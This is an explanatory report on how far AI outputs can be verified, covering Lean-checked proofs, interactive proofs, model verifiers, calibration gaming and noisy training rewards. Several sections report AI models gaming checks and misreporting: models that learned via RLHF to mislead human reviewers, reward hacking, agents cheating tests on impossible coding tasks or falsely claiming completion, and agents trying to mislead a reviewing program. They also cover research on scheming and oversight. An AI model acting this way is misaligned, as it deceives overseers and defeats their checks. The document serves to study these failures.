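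In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n × n table of numbers. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's lower bound on this number grows like the exponential of (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's like the exponential of (log n)^(5/4). 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the Lean versions of the proofs at about 73,000 and 440,000 lines.

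Other projects translated existing human proofs into Lean. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes translating the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

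These agents may have failed thousands of times before reaching the final theorem, but the kernel checked the version that the companies released. This is the clearest case in which a person can trust one output without knowing the system's average accuracy.

The translation also exposed errors in the published arguments. Axiom found that most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

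### What a Lean proof leaves to trust

Someone still has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes trying to compile the Fermat proof and quickly running out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

The user also has to trust the checker. Lean's developers have fixed a soundness bug, and there could be others. Such bugs are especially dangerous with AI-written proofs, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find one. Rechecking the proof with a separately written checker reduces this risk, unless both have the same flaw.

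It is often harder to establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That mistake is harmless, since no one can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If the author had required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

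A reader can rule out such mistakes in a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, quotes the final statement, which takes four lines and requires a, b and c to be positive. The statement of the simple-groups classification, however, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November 2026, the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

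The blogger's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false, so the proof is good evidence that no group is missing. It is weaker evidence that no definition accidentally covers too much, because such a definition could make the theorem weaker but still provable.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the advertised result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume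 it did.

A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without confirming the written argument for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in its paper. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and they also prove that no algorithm can do this reliably. This general limit doesn't stop an expert from confirming that a particular formal statement is the intended one.

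A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a correct statement and a sound checker, but one who wants to reuse a step from the written proof needs to check that step separately. Asher compared parts of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the papers it draws on. Some intermediate results in the Lean proof were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions, although none of the differences examined established an error in the Lean proof or the papers.

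Bob has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If his question was a word problem, checking 42 by substitution helps only if he wrote down the right equation.

### Questions that depend on human judgment

No one can completely define what makes a contract clause acceptable, the way mathematicians can define their terms, so checking an answer to that kind of question must involve consulting a person at some point. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how to minimize these consultations. They model a task as a computation that sometimes queries an outside source, such as an expert or a database.

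These proofs are doubly efficient, meaning the prover needs only a feasible amount of computing and the verifier needs much less. The verifier also consults the source far less often than it would to do the whole task itself. The proofs need only one prover, whereas debate, covered in a later section, uses two models.

No such method can work for every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that if the result depends on every answer from the source, the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a share of up to r of the source's answers change. Leaving out the cryptography, the approach works roughly as follows:

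1. The prover commits to a list of every question to the expert and the expert's supposed answers.
2. The prover shows that the claimed result follows from that list.
3. The verifier puts a random sample of the questions to the real expert and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed result is false, more than a share r of the listed answers must be false. By the 3/n rule, about 3/r random checks will catch at least one false answer 95% of the time. With r at 5%, 60 checks are enough, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. Some of the full protocols need more checks, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers.

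Robustness is a demanding condition, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages, one bad passage is enough to change the verdict, so r is below 0.1% and random checking saves almost nothing. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual slips, but a dishonest prover could still misreport all the answers about one passage. Random checking is better suited to questions about an average, such as whether most of a report's citations are accurate.

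Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that consults the source only once, if the source has the algebraic structure of a low-degree polynomial. A developer can convert any database into this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for an expert's judgment.

### Language models as verifiers

A developer can train a verifier when no one can write one by hand. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider programming tasks that are described in ordinary language and would be impractical to specify formally. The verifier learns from labelled examples to question a prover and decide whether the prover's code meets the description.

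A verifier trained to minimise average error can judge most programs correctly and still accept particular wrong ones. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimise the worst-case error, but a developer can measure that only on the labelled examples. As with the model itself, the verifier's average accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it is right about a particular program.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used existing language models as the prover and the verifier, without further training. The prover gives an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and the exchange lasts at most 12 rounds. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues do not claim any formal soundness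 for this method.

They tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder and covers more subjects.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Share accepted | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
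| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The first row implies that Haiku accepted about 84% of the right answers but also 52% of the wrong ones. Most accepted answers were right largely because Sonnet had answered 77% of the questions correctly. On the harder test, Haiku accepted about 33% of the wrong answers and only 23% of the right ones, so its approval was a reason to trust an answer less. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. The stronger pair in the last row did much better, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

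Agreement among repeated answers is a simpler signal. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This takes eight model calls, compared with about three for the exchange between prover and verifier. The two signals missed different errors. When all eight answers agreed and a stricter version of the verifier also accepted, 96.3% of answers were right.

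In all these tests, the prover defended the answer it judged best. Soundness has to hold against a prover that is trying to mislead, and these acceptance rates put no upper limit on how often such a prover would succeed.

### Human verifiers who make mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows how a person who sometimes makes mistakes can still have a guarantee of soundness. The guarantee requires two numbers for each check: q, the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and h, the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − h(1 − q), even if every botched check ends in a pass.

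The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it once the product of these limits falls to a chosen target, such as 5%. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most 5%, whatever the model replies. Unlike the limit in selective prediction, this one applies to each false claim separately.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing one of its 100 requirements at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict passes a correct check 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out 98% of checks correctly, a schedule must pass 305 checks in a row to meet the 5% target. A valid schedule is guaranteed only about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be quicker and more reliable.

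Random checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. To check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A false product passes this check at most half the time. One study compares five such checks with multiplying the matrices in full, given the same total effort and a 5% target for false acceptance.

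| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false product | Lowest chance of accepting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet the target, but the researchers assumed the human error rates instead of measuring them. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, the chance of accepting a false product with that method fell to 3.4%, which also meets the target.

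In practice, h may be hard to establish. The paper cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' assessments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even with the 3.3% limit, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the model's accuracy. By Bayes' rule, that share would be up to about 0.4% if the model was right 90% of the time, but up to about 78% if it was right 1% of the time.

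### Tasks without a verifier

In theory, verifiers exist for a huge range of problems. Amit and colleagues note that interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. But some of those proofs would need a prover far more powerful than any real computer. Interactive proofs also require an exact definition of a correct answer, which many everyday requests lack. No program can prove that a summary is fair, an essay is persuasive or a business plan is wise, because people have not agreed on exact definitions of those qualities.

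Other questions have a definite answer that depends on facts the verifier can't observe. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from a set of records, but someone has to check separately that the records are true. No one can verify a forecast until the event happens, or, in some cases, a diagnosis until further tests or the course of the illness settle it.

Often a verifier can check only part of an answer. In a financial report, a program can verify the arithmetic while an accountant judges the assumptions. A verifier could confirm that the medical chatbot's advice to stay at home follows from a written guideline and the symptoms the patient typed in, but not that the patient described those symptoms accurately or that the guideline fits this patient.

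## How training pressure or strategy can concentrate errors

When no program can check an answer, a user depends on the model's average accuracy and on reviewers to catch mistakes. How well these protect the user depends on why the model makes mistakes. Errors can concentrate in certain cases for at least three reasons. Some cases are harder than others. Training on human approval mainly removes the errors that people notice. And a strategic predictor, which chooses its outputs partly for their effect on the people who rely on them, may place errors where they serve its aims.

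### One error rate for three causes

In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are wrong and 500 cases are critical. If difficulty is the only cause, and critical cases are ten times as likely to go wrong as ordinary ones, about 48 of the errors fall on critical cases. Training on approval might leave the errors spread evenly, with about 5 on critical cases, but reviewers who would have caught 600 of every 1,000 errors before the training might catch 130 afterward. A strategic predictor that gains from failures on critical cases could get all 500 of them wrong. The error rate is 1% in all three scenarios, so an expert who marks 900 random outputs should expect to find about nine errors in each.

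An evaluator needs other evidence to tell the causes apart. If difficulty is the cause, the evaluator can sort the cases by difficulty and see the error rate rise. If approval training is the cause, experts with plenty of time will find mistakes in answers that ordinary reviewers accepted. Strategic errors are much harder to test for because they depend on who gains from them, so the evaluator has to know the predictor's aims or change what is at stake while keeping the question the same.

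### What training on approval leaves behind

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. A wrong answer that raters accept earns the same reward as a right one, so this training cannot directly remove it.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers out of 10,000, and reviewers catch 600 of them. Training then removes nine-tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others. That leaves 60 errors they catch and 400 they miss. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 4.6%, but reviewers now catch only 13% of the errors instead of 60%. A developer who still believes that reviewers catch 60% will see 60 flagged errors and conclude that reviewers missed about 40, when they missed 400.

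In this example, users are no worse off, because 400 errors got past the reviewers before training too. They would be worse off if training also taught the model to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program. For the questions, the researchers tried both a general reward, learned from people's preferences between chatbots, and one learned from judgments of this task.

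The table shows changes in percentage points after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Outputs approved | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

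Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected fell from 59% to 35%, so training did more than filter out the visible errors. In a pilot study for the programming task, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests from a full set that averaged 34. This reward led the model to write partly incorrect programs that passed the reviewers' own tests.

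The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary training on approval can have this effect, because nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. Wen and colleagues also tested their models with a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance.

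An automatic checker can create the same problem. Researchers use the term reward hacking for when a model raises its score without doing the task better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when correct answers cannot be distinguished from reward-hacked ones using the information available in training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive because the comparison covers one family of models and one set of tasks.

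The pressure can also come from outside training. A user who asks for twenty answers and keeps the one a reviewer likes best is selecting for approval. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that reward hacking can arise from updating a model, choosing among its outputs or revising its instructions. It recommends judging any improvement by evidence independent of the score used to produce it.

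### Bowkis and colleagues on automated research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One proposal is to have AI agents do an increasing share of this research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. The assessment is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and they assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument is about mistakes rather than sabotage.

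The argument rests on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the model in question. If people judge this badly, agents trained on their judgments will make the same mistakes, and reviewers will tend to approve those mistakes.

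Bowkis and colleagues call this an output-level failure, because an individual piece of research is wrong. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the overall assessment combines them wrongly. They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

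An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50%, and each of ten papers reports that the agent passed a test that a non-scheming agent passes 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. If the results are independent, the ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, and that if it is, a scheming agent also passes each test 80% of the time. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. The assessment can therefore be wrong by a factor of almost a hundred even if none of the papers contains a mistake.

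Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to find:

- Training on human feedback optimises the research for approval, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents make mistakes unlike those of people. An agent might, for example, give a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
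- Agents share weights, training methods and data, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate human researchers.
- Agents produce much more research. An assessment that draws on more papers can contain more hidden connections between them, and reviewers have less time for each one.
- Solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues' experiment directly supports the point about approval, though its tasks were simpler than research. The claim about arguments that people can't follow is a prediction about future systems.

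Bowkis and colleagues report that current models have produced false but persuasive mathematical proofs and exaggerated how much work they had finished. They also cite two figures from developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. The two percentages measure different behaviour, so they can't be used to rank the models, but both show how errors can concentrate on the hardest cases. If one task in 200 is impossible and a model cheats on 45% of those, it cheats on only about 0.2% of all tasks, which would hardly change its overall score. Unlike the experimenters, an ordinary user often would not know that a task was impossible.

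### Objections and a test on known failures

One reply is that repeated testing often corrects poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example and accept the point, but they argue that alignment research has no safe way to correct its mistakes like this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone found the error. Their argument is strong where a single failure would be catastrophic, but weaker for faults that first appear in mild forms, which developers can study and correct.

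In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research, arguing that it looks much like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He accepts that other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to judge. The disagreement is partly about how far the two kinds can be separated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine experiment involves many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did.

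In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported how such agents do when success is measurable. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model, and a separate program scored the results on several benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark, which they did not know about, tested whether the gains were real.

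The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of those failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

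In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The setup resembles the plan in which one generation of agents helps align the next.

These results are a success for automated research, but they don't refute Bowkis and colleagues. Fixed benchmarks determined whether a method worked, so the agents did not have to persuade a reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also found that when agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Using several benchmarks and hiding another helped, but this required someone to know which failures to measure.

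The main disagreement is therefore about how much important alignment research can be put in this measurable form. For research that can't, Bowkis and colleagues see two options. Developers can train agents on easier tasks and hope the ability carries over, or break hard judgments into parts that people can check. They consider both options unproven and note that existing methods for breaking up judgments handle correlated evidence poorly.

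### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

In the cases so far, nobody chose where the errors fell. Forecasting theory also covers forecasters who do choose, such as one whose only aim is to pass a calibration test. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast.

An opponent who controls the weather can always make a forecaster who follows a fixed rule fail. *U-Calibration* (2023) describes an opponent who makes it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more and wet otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can become as close to calibrated as desired on any sequence of weather, using only a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

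*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who sees everything that has happened so far but not the forecaster's next random choice.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, and therefore the probability of rain each day. The forecaster could announce that probability, rounded to the nearest of ten values: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.
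2. Rounding would put each forecast off by at most 5 points. After 1,000 days, chance variation would add at most another 5 points on average, so the expected calibration error would be at most 10 points.
3. For every rainmaker's strategy, then, some forecasting strategy does this well. John von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games implies that a single randomised forecasting strategy does as well against all of them.

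With N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, so a million days are enough to guarantee an expected error of one percentage point. Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it, but other researchers have found explicit ones. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper, saying that the result could not be true. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that the guarantee fails if the opponent sees the random choice before setting the weather.

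Always stating the base rate also produces calibrated forecasts without expertise, but only if the long-run frequency is stable and known. Foster and Vohra's method works without this condition, so a good calibration record is not evidence of expertise even when the weather follows no stable pattern. The method requires the outcome after each forecast, so a language model that answers separate questions without feedback couldn't use it.

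### Which tests a forecaster can game

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may have a reason to misreport them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equal periods. Suppose each period lasts 100 days, and the forecaster knows that the daily chance of rain is 50% in the first, 0% in the second and 100% in the third.

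Suppose 54 of the first 100 days turn out wet. An honest forecaster says 50% on all 100 days and has a calibration error of 4 points for that period, or 1.3 points overall. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on eight of the days certain to be dry. Rain has then fallen on 54 of the 108 days with a 50% forecast, so the calibration error is zero. The strategic forecaster improved its calibration score by giving eight forecasts it knew were wrong. Its Brier score, which averages squared errors, would get worse.

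Gokul and colleagues prove that when forecasts come one after another, no measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can always make honesty the best strategy. They also construct measures under which the possible gain from misreporting quickly becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) and related work show that exact honesty can be the best strategy when a forecaster submits all its predictions before seeing any outcomes, as a model does on a benchmark.

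Adding more calibration tests doesn't expose an ignorant forecaster. According to *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a forecaster who knows the list of tests can pass all of them at once, even if the list is countably infinite. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reviews a broader result about tests that use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes. If a forecaster who knows the true process is likely to pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster can choose forecasts at random in a way that is likely to pass too. A penalty for failing doesn't deter the ignorant forecaster, who can be almost certain of passing.

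Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that escapes this result by requiring the expert to state a complete theory in advance. The theory must give the probability of the next outcome after every possible history, including the many that will never happen. The true theory passes with probability one, while any random method of inventing theories is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes. This protection is limited because those sequences may be very unlikely. Given any finite list of processes that might generate the data, an ignorant expert can still make failure improbable under all of them.

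Other solutions add assumptions or incentives. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. It applies to theories in which the order of outcomes does not affect their probability. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. Under some conditions, informed experts will accept the contract and uninformed ones will refuse it.

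### Spending a calibration budget

*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a predictor's designer who knows the true probability in each case and wants to influence what a user does. The user trusts the predictions because their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predictions and outcomes, is within a small limit. The designer can distribute that error across the predictions in any way.

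Feng and Tang prove that, when the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction it gives, at least one best strategy makes low predictions too low, high predictions too high, and those in the middle exact. In some cases, all the error is at one end.

For example, suppose a vendor sells an insurer a model that estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The insurer decides a claim automatically if the estimate is at most 5% or at least 95%, and otherwise sends it to an investigator. The vendor earns a fee for every automatic decision. Of 1,000 claims, 200 have a 7% chance of being fraudulent, 600 have a 50% chance and 200 have a 93% chance.

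With honest estimates, every claim goes to an investigator. If the company changes 7% to 5% and 93% to 95%, it shifts 400 estimates by 2 points each, for an ECE of 0.8 points. The insurer then decides those 400 claims automatically, expecting 20 mistakes but making 28 on average. The company leaves the estimates for the middle claims exact because it would have to shift each one by 45 points to get an automatic decision. If the insurer measures accuracy by counting estimates above 50% as predictions of fraud, the changes don't affect accuracy.

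A second example shows that a designer can still have considerable choice over what a model reports, even if the model must be perfectly calibrated. A recruitment agency earns a fee for each hire. An employer gains 2 units from hiring someone who does well and loses 3 from hiring someone who does not, so it hires anyone whose stated chance of success is at least 60%. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 have a 70% chance of success, 400 have a 40% chance and 400 have a 10% chance.

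| Agency's predictions | Hires | Share who do well | ECE | Employer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's true chance | 200 | 70% | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the agency with no error | 300 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Best for the agency with a 2-point budget | 400 | 55% | 2 points | −100 |

In the second row, the agency says 60% for all 200 strong candidates and for 100 of the middling ones. On average, exactly 60% of these 300 people do well, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the employer gains nothing from them. In the third row, the agency also says 60% for another 100 middling candidates. The employer would now do better to hire nobody, even though the ECE is 2 points, which would look very good in an evaluation.

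More calibration error isn't always worse for the user. Feng and Tang give a case in which a designer who is allowed a small calibration error helps the user more than one who is allowed none. They also suggest that their theorem may explain why neural networks are often miscalibrated at the extremes, if the training objective is treated as the designer's payoff. This is speculative because ordinary training has no designer deciding how to use an allowed amount of calibration error, so miscalibration at both extremes is weak evidence of strategy.

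*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy. Decision calibration requires predictions to be right on average among the cases in which the user takes each action. The agency's third strategy fails this requirement, because the employer hires 400 people at a stated 60% and only 55% do well, and the insurance company's estimates fail it too. Tang and colleagues prove that a user who acts on decision-calibrated predictions can't do better by consistently replacing one action with another, such as rejecting everyone they would have hired. But the agency's second strategy meets the requirement, and the employer still gets no benefit from what the agency knows. The designer remains free to choose among the permitted predictors for its own benefit.

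### Evidence of deliberate concentration

The forecasting results show what a strategic predictor could do, but Feng and Tang do not report that any company has done it. The figures on impossible coding tasks are clear evidence that some language models act to obtain a score instead of doing the task. But none of the experiments described here found a current model that is accurate in general and saves its errors for cases where they serve some further aim.

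Chen and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They checked 1,601 attempts by their automated researchers and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals, so some of the behaviour was deliberate. The agents apparently did this to get a better result on the assigned task, and no cheating attempt became a method that the researchers reported. The 39 cases include only those that the monitor caught, but Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues likewise say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions while reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions.

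This is some reassurance about current models, but a good average score adds little to it. A model that failed deliberately on one case in 100,000 would pass 900 random checks about 99% of the time, even if it made no effort to hide. If a model can recognise tests, its error rate in testing is also an unreliable guide to its error rate in use, because its errors may differ between the two.

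## When average feedback is enough for training

A developer training a model doesn't have to rely on any single label, unlike a person who is relying on one of the model's outputs. Training changes the model in many small steps, and each step combines feedback on many outputs, so mistakes in individual labels can cancel out as long as they don't all push the model in the same direction.

### Random and systematic errors

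Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning with a verifier, a common way to train reasoning models. The model answers a question several times, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The verifier may be a program that compares answers with a key, a set of tests for code, or another language model. Each training step follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction of change that would raise the average reward fastest. The estimate only has to be right on average, because independent errors in many small steps tend to cancel.

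*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on something about the question or the answer, such as the topic or wording.

Suppose a verifier makes random errors, accepting 20% of wrong answers (false positives) and rejecting 10% of right ones (false negatives). A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap between them, which training relies on, has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. In general, the gap is:

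J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Given one right answer and one wrong one, this verifier rewards the right answer more 72% of the time, both equally 26% of the time and the wrong answer more 2% of the time. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the average rewards differ by 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05, so training will almost certainly favour right answers. More data can make up for random errors as long as J is positive. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same reward on average and more data doesn't help. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

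Suppose a medical chatbot trains on 1,000 questions, five of which describe asthma attacks. On those five, the verifier always rewards "see a doctor within two days" and never rewards "go to the emergency department". It is right on 99.5% of the questions, but J is −1 for asthma attacks, so every training step on those questions makes the dangerous advice more likely. The model might still get asthma right by generalising from other emergencies, but the feedback on asthma works against that. A second verifier flips 20% of its rewards at random, independently for each answer. It is right only 80% of the time, but J is 0.6 on every kind of question, so training makes the right advice about asthma more likely.

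### How much random error training tolerated

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this kind of training. In that model, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero whenever J is positive, and random errors only slow the process. With a J of 0.5, training takes about twice as long. This result requires the model being trained to give a right answer at least occasionally, since otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. The result also changes if the developer adds a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and running it longer doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

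The researchers tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verifier's rewards at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
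| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J mattered as predicted. Training still helped when the verifier rejected 70% of right answers, but it destroyed the model's ability when J was only slightly negative. The models trained with noisy rewards ended below the model trained with accurate rewards, and two passes through the data were too few to show whether they would have caught up. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives, although the formula for J weights them equally.

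Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a higher tolerance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at it with a set probability. Compared with training on accurate tests, the final score was within one percentage point at reversal rates up to 20%, two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because each rate had only three to six training runs. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

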